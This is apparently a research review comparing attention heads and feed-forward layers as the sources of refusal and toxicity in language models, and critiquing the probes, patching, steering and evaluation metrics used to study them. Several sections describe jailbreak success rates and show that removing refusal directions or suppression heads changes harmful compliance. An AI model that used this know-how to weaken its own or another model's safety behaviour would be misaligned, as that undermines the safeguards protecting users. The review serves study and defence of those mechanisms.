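Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained probes for 55 kinds of harmful request on Llama 3.1 8B. Average accuracy was 90% on attention outputs and 89% on the residual stream, which also contains the feed-forward contributions. It dropped to 65% and 60%, respectively, on prompts from other collections. Each probe learned from only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts, so it could easily have learned something incidental. Some probes rated words such as "say" and "stopped" among the most harmful.

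When the researchers removed a probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, accuracy stayed high. The two groups of prompts therefore differed along more than one direction, even within a single component. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports a similar result for sycophancy probes, whose accuracy peaked in the middle layers whether they used head outputs, feed-forward outputs or the residual stream.

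*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough comparison. It covers 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, each a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. In all 36 models, probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better with attention outputs than with feed-forward outputs. The gap was largest in the early layers, and the feed-forward probes still did better than chance.

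Weng and colleagues also trained probes on the residual stream just before and just after each attention and feed-forward layer added its output. Attention made the two groups of prompts easier to separate, mainly in the early layers, while feed-forward layers made almost no difference or slightly reduced the separation. Weng and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layers receive the information from the residual stream, so their output is largely redundant.

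A second measurement points the other way. The researchers calculated how far each part's addition moved the predicted next token towards words typical of refusing and away from words typical of complying:

refusal evidence = log Σ exp(scores of refusal words) − log Σ exp(scores of compliance words)

In all 18 instruction-trained models, feed-forward layers raised this figure for harmful prompts relative to harmless ones more than attention did. Most of the increase came near the end of the network.

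Harmful prompts were about as easy to detect in the base models as in the trained versions, but the base models' feed-forward layers added less refusal evidence in every pair. The information that a prompt was harmful was therefore present before training taught the models to act on it. In six models that reason before answering, probes could detect the harmful request throughout the reasoning, but the feed-forward layers added little refusal evidence until the answer was about to begin.

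These results concern refusal. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) examines toxic wording by reading several parts of the same model. It uses a lens, a tool that translates a component's output into words much as Geva and colleagues did, but with a small trained correction to match the model's final predictions more closely.

The lens can find toxic words in attention heads too. For each head in Llama 3 8B, the researchers counted the toxic words among its top 50 tokens on 200 toxic prompts. Five heads accounted for about 35% of the total. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the top five accounted for only 10%, so steering a handful of heads may become less effective as models grow. With other lenses, the share in the 8B model was 16 to 20%, although all of them ranked the same head first. *Head Pursuit* (2025) also used toxic words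 to find heads, in Mistral. Inverting those heads made the model's text less toxic, while changing random heads did not.

Pettyjohn and colleagues then compared six kinds of location in the 8B model, including the inputs and outputs of attention and feed-forward layers. At each, they measured how much toxicity the lens detected and how much the model's toxicity fell when they subtracted a toxic direction there. The two rankings were negatively correlated (−0.43). The lens detected the least toxicity in feed-forward outputs, but editing them reduced the model's toxicity the most, by 34%, compared with about 11% for the original method of editing only attention heads. The lens detected a lot of toxicity in feed-forward inputs, but editing them made the model more toxic.

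The correlation of −0.43 could easily be due to chance because it covers only six kinds of location, and the lens relied on a word list biased towards explicit abuse. Even so, intervening worked best at the feed-forward outputs, where toxicity was hardest to detect.

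## Causal tests of attention and feed-forward layers

To find out whether a model uses the information in a component, researchers have to change the component and see what happens to the output. They have done this with attention heads and feed-forward layers, mostly in separate experiments, and usually find that the part they tested affects the output.

### Removal, swapping and mediation analysis

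The simplest test, ablation, replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many texts, and compares the model's behaviour before and after. The component may never normally output zero, so setting it to zero can make the model break down for reasons unrelated to toxicity.

Swapping, or activation patching, avoids some of these problems. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, record a component's output on one, and insert it while the model processes the other. Mediation analysis uses such swaps to trace how a change in the prompt reaches the model's output. The total effect is the change in the model's output when the prompt changes, and the indirect effect through a component is the change when the prompt stays the same and only that component's output is swapped.

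In the earlier worked example, replacing the insult with a neutral word lowered the toxic total from 5.2 to 2.0. If we keep the insult and insert only the head's output from the neutral text, the head adds 0.2, the neuron adds 1.2, and the total is again 2.0. The head therefore carries the whole effect of 3.2. If we insert only the neuron's output from the neutral text, the head still adds 1.0 and the total is 2.8, so the neuron carries 2.4, or 75% of the effect. Both results are correct, because the signal passes through the head and then mostly through the neuron. But a researcher who swapped only heads or only neurons could easily conclude that the layer they tested was the source of the toxicity.

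### Tracing harmful requests through six models

Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, applied mediation analysis to six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, only some of which were trained to follow instructions. They paired harmful requests from AdvBench with harmless ones that another model had written by changing as few words as possible. For example, "Write a tutorial on how to make an bomb" became a request for a tutorial on making a book.

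For each pair, the program recorded the probabilities of the next token after the harmful prompt and after the harmless one. It then ran the harmful prompt again with one component's output taken from the harmless run. The indirect effect of component M is

IE(M) = ‖P_harmful − P_harmless‖ − ‖P*_harmful(M) − P_harmless‖

where P* gives the probabilities after the swap and ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute differences over the whole vocabulary. The score is positive if the swap brings the model's prediction closer to its prediction for the harmless prompt.

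Swapping the feed-forward output in the late layers gave positive scores, which peaked at about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.05 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and 0.01 in Llama-3.2-3B. A score can't exceed the original distance between the two predictions, which is at most 2. Swapping the attention output had almost no effect in most layers. In the first layer it gave strongly negative scores, which means the swap moved the prediction further from the harmless one. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful text results from failures in the feed-forward layers rather than in attention.

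The score doesn't measure harm, though. Suppose a model begins its response to the bomb request with "Sorry" (probability 0.8) or "Sure" (0.2), and its response to the book request with "Sorry" (0.1) or "Sure" (0.9). The distance between the two predictions is 1.4. If a swap changes the probabilities for the bomb request to 0.7 and 0.3, the distance falls to 1.2 and the component scores 0.2, but the model is now more likely to explain how to make a bomb. In a model that refuses harmful requests, a high score therefore suggests that the component supports refusal. Ganguli and Moraffah partly adopt this reading. They attribute harmful generation to the late feed-forward layers in their abstract, but say in their conclusion that the same layers generate the refusal signal.

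Refusal can't easily explain all of the results either. Qwen2.5-7B scored as high as its instruction-trained version, and Qwen2.5-3B, which also lacks that training, scored highest of all. Part of the effect may be due to topic, because a text about bombs continues differently from a text about books whether or not the model objects to either. For this pair in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, swaps at layers 22 and 24 changed the most probable next token from "calor" to "shelter". Neither word looks like the start of a refusal or of a bomb tutorial, though the researchers describe the change as bypassing the model's safety guardrails. A useful control would be to swap activations between two harmless prompts, such as requests about cakes and books. If the late feed-forward layers scored just as high, the effect would have little to do with harm.

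The scores for whole layers also don't match the paper's description of the test. According to the paper, the program replaced every hidden state at a layer with the one from the harmless run. Everything the model computes afterwards depends only on those states, so with prompts of equal length the output should match the harmless prediction exactly, and every layer should get the highest possible score. Instead, the middle layers scored about zero and the last layer scored below zero in all six models. The program presumably replaced something else, and the scores are hard to interpret without knowing what.

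The researchers also swapped small slices of the feed-forward outputs, such as two coordinates at a time. The effects were around one ten-thousandth, and in most models no layer stood out clearly. This fits better with many small contributions adding up than with a few decisive neurons, which should have produced a few large effects. The researchers, however, take it as confirmation that a sparse set of neurons controls harmful output.

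In a practical test, adding a steering vector to the residual stream at the three layers with the highest scores improved the defence against harmful prompts by about 4%. An edit to the residual stream affects all later attention and feed-forward layers, so this result doesn't show whether feed-forward layers are a better target than attention.

The near-zero scores for attention are weaker evidence than they seem. If heads in many layers pass on the information that the request is about a bomb, the other layers still do so when one layer's attention output is replaced. Weng and colleagues found that attention makes harmful prompts easier to separate mainly in the early layers, while the feed-forward layers add most of the evidence for refusal near the end. Replacing one component's output in a late layer would therefore mostly measure the feed-forward layers' contribution to refusal.

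### Heads that support or suppress refusal

Experiments on individual heads give different results. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a probe on the final layer to predict whether a model would refuse, then applied it at every token of the reasoning. In several poorly defended models, the predicted chance of refusal rose and stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. These tokens mark the end of the reasoning and are nearly the same in every response.

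To see which heads caused the drop, the researchers took each head's addition to the residual stream at that point and calculated its score on the probe:

score = wᵀ × (the head's addition) + b

where w and b are the probe's weights and offset. Most heads had little influence, but a small number, scattered through the deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. The researchers call them refusal suppression heads.

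This score covers only a head's direct contribution, so Yin and colleagues also tested the heads by removing them. They set the selected heads' outputs to zero and rescaled the result to keep its magnitude stable. Removing 3% of the heads lowered the attack success rate to below 10%. Before the edit, two of the models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had rates of 31% and 32% on JailbreakBench, a collection of direct harmful requests. The researchers didn't remove 10% of the heads during generation because the text could then collapse.

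Yin and colleagues studied attention heads partly because of earlier work by Zhou and colleagues, which they cite as evidence that heads play a key role in safety. They left the feed-forward layers largely unexplored, so the experiment shows that certain heads can prevent a refusal, but not that these heads matter more than feed-forward neurons.

In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found attention heads with the opposite role. Qwen3-4B can answer with or without written reasoning, and it gave harmful answers to 22.9% of harmful requests with reasoning and 15.4% without. With reasoning off, some heads attended strongly to the empty space where the reasoning would have been. Removing these heads lowered the model's score on a refusal probe much more than removing random heads.

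Yan and colleagues also tested feed-forward neurons. They paired harmful requests with versions reworded so that models would clearly refuse, and selected the neurons whose activations rose most on the reworded versions. Setting these neurons to zero raised the rate of harmful answers by 13.3 percentage points on average, while zeroing random neurons lowered it by 2.2 points. But accuracy in mathematics also fell by 18.2 points, compared with 7.3 for random neurons, so the selected neurons weren't specific to safety. The researchers measured the effect of the heads with a probe and the effect of the neurons by judging responses, so we can't use their results to rank the two.

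*Head Pursuit* reports similar evidence for toxic text. In Mistral, intervening on 32 selected heads reduced the number of toxic continuations to 66% of the original count on RealToxicityPrompts and 49% on a second set of prompts. With 32 random heads, the typical counts were 113% and 95%. With only eight selected heads, the counts fell to 83%.

These results are compatible with the near-zero scores that Ganguli and Moraffah found for attention. A layer can contain heads that support refusal and heads that suppress it. Swapping the whole attention output changes both, and their effects may cancel, whereas removing only the suppressing heads shifts the balance toward refusal. The experiments also used different models, and one measured the next token while the other measured complete answers.

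### Why removing a component can have little effect

A component may be important even if removing it changes very little, because other components may compensate for its loss (self-repair). Yin and colleagues say this limits what removing heads can achieve.

To add self-repair to the worked example, suppose a second head in a later layer adds 1.0 to the toxic direction whenever the total so far is below 2. In the original run the total is 5.2, so this backup head does nothing. Removing the first head lowers the total to 1.2, and the backup head then raises it to 2.2. Removal now appears to reduce toxicity by 3.0, although the first head was responsible for 4.0 of the original total. If the backup head added 4.0 instead, removing the first head would seem to have no effect. Removing the backup head alone would also change nothing, so the effect would show only when both were removed and the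 total fell to 1.2.

Self-repair therefore tends to make removal tests underestimate a component's importance, and the rescaling between layers can add to the error by enlarging any remaining toxic signal. This is a particular problem for methods that edit a few attention heads, because later heads and feed-forward layers can both compensate. Removal tests also sometimes overestimate importance, because zeroing a component that does several jobs can stop toxic output simply by leaving the model unable to write coherent text. Experiments need to report fluency and compare the result with the effect of zeroing random components.

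### Weakening feed-forward neurons

Geva and colleagues translated neurons' output vectors into lists of words, and made GPT-2 less toxic by strengthening a few neurons whose vectors favour harmless words. In *Whispering Experts*, Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024) instead weakened neurons that respond to toxic text. Their method, AurA, covers the outputs of every linear layer except those in attention.

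AurA first measures how well each neuron distinguishes 500 toxic comments from 2,000 harmless ones. For each comment, it takes the neuron's highest response to any token. From these responses it calculates the neuron's ROC AUC, or AUROC, the same measure that researchers use to compare toxicity classifiers. A useless neuron scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The program multiplies the response of every neuron that scores above 0.5 by

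factor = 1 − 2 × (AUROC − 0.5)

The method halves the output of a neuron with an AUROC of 0.75 and sets the output of a perfect detector, with an AUROC of 1, to zero. The scaling factors don't depend on the input, so building them into the weights once lets the model run at its normal speed.

The table compares AurA with zeroing the neurons that best detect toxicity. The researchers zeroed however many neurons worked best for each model. Each cell gives the toxicity score on RealToxicityPrompts, with perplexity on Wikipedia text in brackets.

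| Model | No change | Neurons set to zero | AurA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 (29.1) | 0.348 (28.9) | 0.289 (28.1) |
| Falcon-7B | 0.382 (9.0) | 0.346 (9.0) | 0.180 (9.5) |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 (7.4) | 0.389 (7.4) | 0.243 (7.6) |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 (6.0) | 0.290 (6.0) | 0.187 (6.3) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 (6.0) | 0.131 (7.9) | 0.218 (8.0) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 (6.2) | 0.103 (6.8) | 0.173 (7.0) |

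AurA reduced toxicity in every model, by a factor of 2.2 in Mistral-7B. It did much better than zeroing neurons in the older models, but zeroing did better in Llama 2 and Mistral. Suau and colleagues point out that Mistral uses gated feed-forward layers, unlike the older models, and leave the explanation for later work. Most current models also have gated layers, so the results from older models may not apply to them.

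On MPT-7B, the researchers also halved the responses of random neurons. This made the model's predictions worse and left toxicity almost unchanged, so the choice of neurons matters. The number of neurons matters too, since zeroing every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 pushed perplexity above 1,000.

AurA also reduced toxicity when combined with written instructions. Asking Falcon-7B-Instruct to be polite reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.28 on average, and adding AurA raised this factor to 2.35. Under instructions to write toxic text, AurA roughly halved the toxicity. It failed on some instructions to be unethical or foolish, perhaps because the comments used to find the neurons didn't cover those traits.

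These results show that we can reduce toxicity considerably without editing attention. As with steering heads, though, reducing toxicity this way doesn't show where it originates. In the worked example, halving the neuron's response would lower the total from 5.2 to 3.4, even though the head caused most of that response. AurA chooses neurons by how well they detect toxicity in input text, so many of them may be passing on a signal from attention.

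AurA helps explain why steering vectors in the feed-forward layers damaged the text so badly in the DeStein experiments. Feed-forward layers evidently tolerate some edits better than others. Scaling down a neuron's response has no effect when the neuron is inactive, but adding a constant vector affects every token, including those unrelated to toxicity.

### How preference training reduces toxicity

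Another way to study the cause of toxic text is to train a model to avoid it and see what changed inside. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. It minimises

loss = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

where y⁺ is the preferred text, y⁻ is the rejected one, π and π₀ are the probabilities under the trained model and the original, β is a constant and σ is the sigmoid function. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred text more likely, and the rejected text less likely, than they were originally.

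Lee and colleagues used this method on GPT-2 Medium, the model in which they had found 128 neurons with toxic output vectors. They built 24,576 training pairs, each with a normal continuation of a Wikipedia sentence and a toxic one produced by steering the model with PPLM. Training on these pairs lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

The training hardly changed the toxic neurons' output vectors, although the researchers had expected it to. The rest of the network also barely changed, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. But the toxic neurons activated less strongly, because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream. The neurons could still promote abusive text, and the researchers could make the trained model toxic again by reactivating them.

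An attention edit could in principle work the same way, but the experiment doesn't show that attention produced the shift, because training also changed earlier feed-forward layers.

The researchers also subtracted single vectors from the original model's final residual stream. Subtracting the output vector of the most toxic neuron lowered the toxicity score to 0.305, and subtracting their probe's direction lowered it to 0.245. Both times, perplexity rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24, about the same as after DPO. These results show that the directions affect toxic output, but they don't show which components produced the signal.

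Lee and colleagues attributed DPO's effect mainly to toxic neurons activating less. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* by swapping activations between models instead of between prompts. In the model before DPO, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly through these neurons, the swap should have reproduced most of the reduction in toxicity. It reproduced only 23.9% of the reduction in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral-7B, 3.1% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

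The rest came from small changes across the network. After DPO, slightly more than half of the feed-forward neurons contributed less to the toxic direction, and the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that contributed less into four groups, according to whether a neuron's output vector pointed towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative. Lee and colleagues had considered only the group with toxic output vectors and positive activations. But a neuron whose vector points away from toxicity can also reduce toxicity by becoming more active.

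The table gives toxicity scores from Detoxify. The last column gives the scores after a simpler edit, which needs no DPO model and changes the activations of about half the neurons by 1%, each in the direction that reduces toxicity.

| Model | Original | Swap 256 toxic neurons | Swap all four groups | DPO | 1% edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 | 0.203 |
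| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.216 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.125 |

The 1% edit works surprisingly well. No single neuron changes much, but in Llama 3.1 8B about 250,000 small changes all push in the same direction. However, the edit also reduced the overlap between the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO.

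Swapping all four groups beat DPO in two models partly because the researchers chose only neurons that had moved away from toxicity. The swap therefore left out the DPO changes that had moved neurons towards it.

Yang and colleagues disagree with Lee and colleagues about the same method on the same small model, and swapping neuron activations is the more direct test. Toxic neurons have some effect, but DPO doesn't depend mainly on them. The experiment still can't separate the effects of attention from those of the feed-forward layers. DPO also changed the attention weights and outputs, which changed the inputs to the feed-forward neurons. Setting the neurons to their activations after DPO therefore also includes whatever attention contributed to those activations. The experiment didn't swap the attention outputs alone.

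### Steering selected coordinates of the residual stream

If toxicity is spread over many neurons, it may make more sense to edit the residual stream, where their contributions are combined. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) refined this approach by changing only some of the stream's coordinates at each token. The paper calls these coordinates neurons, but they differ from the feed-forward neurons that AurA weakens because each one contains contributions from both attention and feed-forward layers.

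GAPS extends two earlier methods, CAST and DSAS, which decide at each token whether or how strongly to add a steering vector. It then applies two further tests to each coordinate. The first, done in advance, checks whether the coordinate distinguishes toxic from harmless text much better than chance. The second checks whether its current value is more typical of toxic text or of harmless text, assuming that the values follow a normal distribution in each case. The update is

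h ← h + α × g × (m₁ ⊙ m₂) ⊙ v

where h is the residual stream, v is the steering vector, α is its strength and g is the decision made by CAST or DSAS. The entries of m₁ and m₂ are 1 for coordinates that pass the first and second test and 0 for the others. Suppose a coordinate averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on harmless text, with equal spread. GAPS would change it when its value is 1.5 but leave it alone at 0.5, where ordinary steering would push it further down.

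Fereidouni and colleagues steered one layer of each model and compared the lowest toxicity each method reached without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU performance by more than 3%. In Gemma 3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.52% with DSAS and 0.48% with DSAS and GAPS. In Qwen3 1.7B, the rates were 6.42%, 4.06% and 2.32%. The second test accounted for most of the reduction. Without the first test, the rates were 1.26% in Gemma and 1.86% in Qwen, so including it slightly increased toxicity in Qwen.

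These improvements are large, but the researchers picked the best strength for each method from a range, which tends to make results look better than they are when toxic text is already rare. The finding that coordinates should change only when their current values look toxic is consistent with the AttentionSwitch experiments, where a factor that varied from token to token worked much better than a fixed one. Neither result depends on knowing whether attention or a feed-forward layer produced the signal.

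### Comparisons on the same model

A fair test would edit attention, the feed-forward layers and both together in the same model, with the same data. The DeStein experiments come closest for toxic text, since they included all three versions. Editing attention alone gave the best result, but the steering strength was probably unsuitable for the feed-forward layers. In Llama 3 8B, by contrast, Pettyjohn and colleagues found that subtracting a toxic direction worked best at the feed-forward outputs. *LinEAS* (2025) compares steering at the attention output with steering after the normalisation steps, so it doesn't settle whether attention or the feed-forward layers are the better place to edit. It reports that two older methods made DeepSeek-7B and Qwen-1.5B slightly more toxic when applied after normalisation. Its own method, which trains the edits for all layers together, was much less sensitive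 to location.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* reports that steering attention heads controlled sycophancy more stably than steering feed-forward layers or the residual stream. Stronger edits to the feed-forward layers or residual stream didn't reliably have stronger effects, and editing several feed-forward layers at once often produced repetitive or meaningless text, even though probes on the same layers were accurate.

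Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) offer a possible explanation for such differences in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*. They chose separately where to calculate a steering vector and where to add it, two choices that most steering experiments combine. Their refusal direction was the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. When a detector flagged a new prompt as harmful, the program added this direction throughout the response.

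The table gives attack success rates on Mistral-7B for jailbreaks that force an affirmative opening, which succeeded 98% of the time without a defence.

| Direction calculated from | Direction added to | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | Attention output | 15% |
| Attention output | Residual stream | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 48% |

With 100 prompts, the difference between 15% and 23% could be chance. A large effect of location would also be surprising, because anything added to the attention output goes straight into the residual stream. The source of the direction mattered more. At the strengths used, the direction calculated from the residual stream tended to make the text break down, though it could work at lower strengths. A direction calculated from the feed-forward output was as usable as one from the attention output. Bosco and Srinivasan suggest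 that a direction is cleaner when calculated from what a layer has just added than from the accumulated total.

This suggests that experiments like DeStein's may compare the quality of steering vectors more than the importance of the places where they are added. It doesn't explain why feed-forward vectors did badly in DeStein's experiments but well in those by Pettyjohn and colleagues. The experiments used different models and steering strengths, and either difference could be the reason.

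The same researchers also tested Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention that passes information between tokens through a running state. They rotated Llama's internal vectors to match Falcon-Mamba's and used this rotation to transfer Llama's refusal direction. Removing the transferred direction raised the share of harmful prompts that Falcon-Mamba answered from 10.5% to 44%, while removing a random direction gave 9%. Adding a refusal direction calculated in Falcon-Mamba itself lowered the success rate of forced-opening jailbreaks from 98% to 5%. Refusal therefore doesn't require attention heads, even if particular heads influence it in models that have them.

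As a defence, this kind of steering did no better than returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector fired. The experiments also concern harmful requests rather than toxic text. No published study of toxic text seems to edit attention alone, the feed-forward layers alone and both together, with the strength of each edit tuned so that the output is equally fluent in all three cases.

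## Human ratings, automatic scores and side effects

Comparing edits at equal fluency requires good measures of fluency, toxicity and refusal. Most studies of attention steering rely on automatic scores for all three, and errors in these scores can change which method looks best.

### Toxicity classifiers

Perspective, the classifier behind many published toxicity figures, will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, won't help users move to a replacement. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models. From January 2027, nobody will be able to repeat those measurements or run TIDE as published, since it depends on Perspective. The researchers have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets,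 but these don't cover new output from steered models.

Scores from different years were hard to compare even before this, because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment that rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. Comparisons are more reliable when researchers run every method themselves and score all the output at the same time.

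A Perspective score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of readers would object to the text, or that it is twice as bad as one that scores 0.4. The classifier processes only the first 501 characters and doesn't account for who is speaking to whom. It also tends to miss hatred that a reader can recognise only from background knowledge, so a steering method that replaced slurs with polite contempt could get a very low toxicity score. Something like this may have happened when Yi and colleagues steered Llama-2-chat.

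Detoxify, which Wang and colleagues used to score CausalDetox, is not an independent check on Perspective. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it was trained on comments Jigsaw published for three competitions, and its documentation warns that it treats swearing as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intention. They also report that DExperts was trained on labels produced by Perspective. This supports the suspicion that part of DExperts' lead over toxification reversal came from matching Perspective's scoring patterns.

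Classifiers also tend to give African American English higher toxicity scores than it deserves. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) summarises two studies from 2019. In one, models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in this dialect offensive. The other found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. Part of the problem lies in the training labels, because annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect were less likely to call it offensive.

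Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a classifier from the makers of Detoxify, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for the African American English tweets and 0.148 for the others. Nobody checked whether the tweets were harmless, and a model had assigned the dialect labels, so some of the gap could reflect real differences in content. Comparing two sentences that differ in one word avoids this problem. The classifier gave a sentence about a Christian man pointing a gun at a woman 0.68, and the same sentence about a Muslim man 0.90.

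A steering vector could therefore lower a model's toxicity score by making it avoid a dialect or stop mentioning certain groups, and an average score wouldn't reveal this. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could suppress marginalised voices but report no results by dialect or group.

### Refusal phrases and model judges

The measurement problem is at least as serious for jailbreaks. The table shows average attack success rates on Vicuna-13B for some of the defences in the DETAM experiments, under both of Li and colleagues' measures.

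| Defence | Refusal phrases | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 61.6% |
| RA-LLM | 76.8% | 24.8% |
| SmoothLLM | 50.6% | 44.0% |
| PAT | 33.2% | 15.6% |
| DETAM | 4.0% | 2.2% |

RA-LLM, which checks whether the model's response is consistent with its safety training, is nearly useless by the first measure but stops more than half of the successful attacks by the second. The two measures also reverse the ranking of RA-LLM and SmoothLLM, which randomly alters several copies of a prompt and combines the results. DETAM has the lowest attack success rate in this test by both measures.

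The two measures misclassify different kinds of response. The phrase list includes "illegal" and "not possible", so a guide to burglary that mentions that burglary is illegal would count as a refusal. Nonsense and off-topic answers usually count as successful attacks under the phrase list. GPT-4o rated responses from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a successful attack, so a largely harmful answer rated 9 counted as a successful defence. Vague, irrelevant or partly harmful responses would explain RA-LLM's figures, but Li and colleagues don't say whether RA-LLM produced such responses.

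Phrase searches remain popular because they take almost no compute. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) searched about 215,000 responses for 30 phrases. It also reports results from a model judge, so readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the scoring method.

Model judges also make errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses. A classifier built for the task found 97% of the harmful responses, but about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. Three general chat models found between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. If half of all responses were harmful and the judges were right about the same share of the responses they flagged, the measured attack success rate would be about 58% with the classifier and about 4% with the most lenient chat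 model.

Other researchers have found model judges that overstate how often attacks succeed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), average vulnerability was 0.477 according to a model judge and 0.301 according to people. The model misclassified 212 refusals as compliance and only 10 compliant responses as refusals. Bosco and Srinivasan checked their judge on 97 responses and found five errors, all safe responses counted as successful attacks. These errors made their defences look slightly worse than they were.

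Scoring errors can change the ranking of systems when they affect some systems more than others. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a rule-based judge. According to a ChatGPT judge, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet, which reverses the order.

Obidov and colleagues scored AttentionSwitch with WildGuard, a safety classifier. One person who didn't know which defence had produced each response agreed with WildGuard on 525 of 540 examples, and disagreed on 3.9% of those with harmful prompts. Errors of that size can't explain why AttentionSwitch raised the average rejection rate from 71% to 97%. They could affect its 2-point advantage over a version using attention heads chosen by ASGuard's procedure, if they favoured one version over the other.

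### The human test of CausalDetox

Wang and colleagues also had people rate text from Llama-3-8B. They took 20 prompts from each of their three datasets and generated a continuation of each with the unsteered model, with ITI and with CausalDetox. Two raters marked each text as toxic (1) or non-toxic (0) and rated its fluency from 0 to 2. They saw the texts in random order, without labels.

| | Toxicity | Fluency |
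|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.240 | 1.89 |
| ITI | 0.203 | 1.75 |
| CausalDetox | 0.184 | 1.79 |

The toxicity ratings fell by 23% with CausalDetox and 15% with ITI, but these percentages mean little with so few texts. The difference between CausalDetox and the unsteered model is three to four texts out of 60. If we treat the groups as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.09. The difference between CausalDetox and ITI is about one text. All three groups used the same prompts, so comparing ratings prompt by prompt might narrow the interval, but the paper doesn't report individual ratings.

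A test with independent groups would need about 800 texts per system for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference as large as the one between CausalDetox and the unsteered model. Detecting the difference between CausalDetox and ITI would take nearly 7,000 per system.

The raters agreed on toxicity for 87% of the texts. Two people who each labeled a random fifth of the texts toxic would agree on about two-thirds of them, so this agreement is moderately good. The raters disagreed on about eight texts in every 60, more than twice the difference the test was meant to measure.

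Both raters co-wrote the paper, and the rating guide may have undermined the blinding. Its examples of non-toxic text include one sentence about marriage and mutual respect and another about immigrants contributing to the economy. Both closely match CausalDetox outputs that the paper presents as successes, while the guide's toxic examples resemble the unsteered outputs. A rater who knew these examples might have recognised which system wrote a similar text. The three averages are also slightly odd, because with 60 texts and two raters each should be a whole number divided by 120, and none is.

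Still, the human ratings agree in direction with the automatic ones. Averaged over the three datasets, CausalDetox lowered the Detoxify score by 26% and ITI lowered it by 20%. But the human test adds only a little evidence to the twelve Detoxify comparisons.

The human and automatic ratings of fluency differ. On the same scale the human raters used, GPT-4o-mini's average rating over the three datasets was 1.46 both without steering and with CausalDetox. The human raters saw a small loss in fluency, although this too could be due to chance.

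Perplexity can miss changes in quality as well. Wang and colleagues calculated it with the model that had generated the text, so it mainly measures how far the text departs from that model's usual output. Repetitive text can get a good score because each repetition is easy to predict. When CausalDetox steered Qwen-7B on ToxiGen, perplexity rose only from 9.5 to 10.3, but GPT-4o-mini's fluency rating fell from 1.58 to 1.38. With Llama-3-8B, perplexity didn't change and the fluency rating rose from 1.50 to 1.74.

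### Losses in ability

CausalDetox made all four main models worse at arithmetic. The table gives their accuracy on GSM8K at the settings Wang and colleagues used for the main toxicity results, with a strength of 5 throughout.

| Model | Heads steered | Unsteered | CausalDetox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36 | 51.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen-7B | 36 | 75.0% | 71.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 64.3% | 59.7% |
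| Vicuna-7B | 18 | 46.0% | 40.5% |

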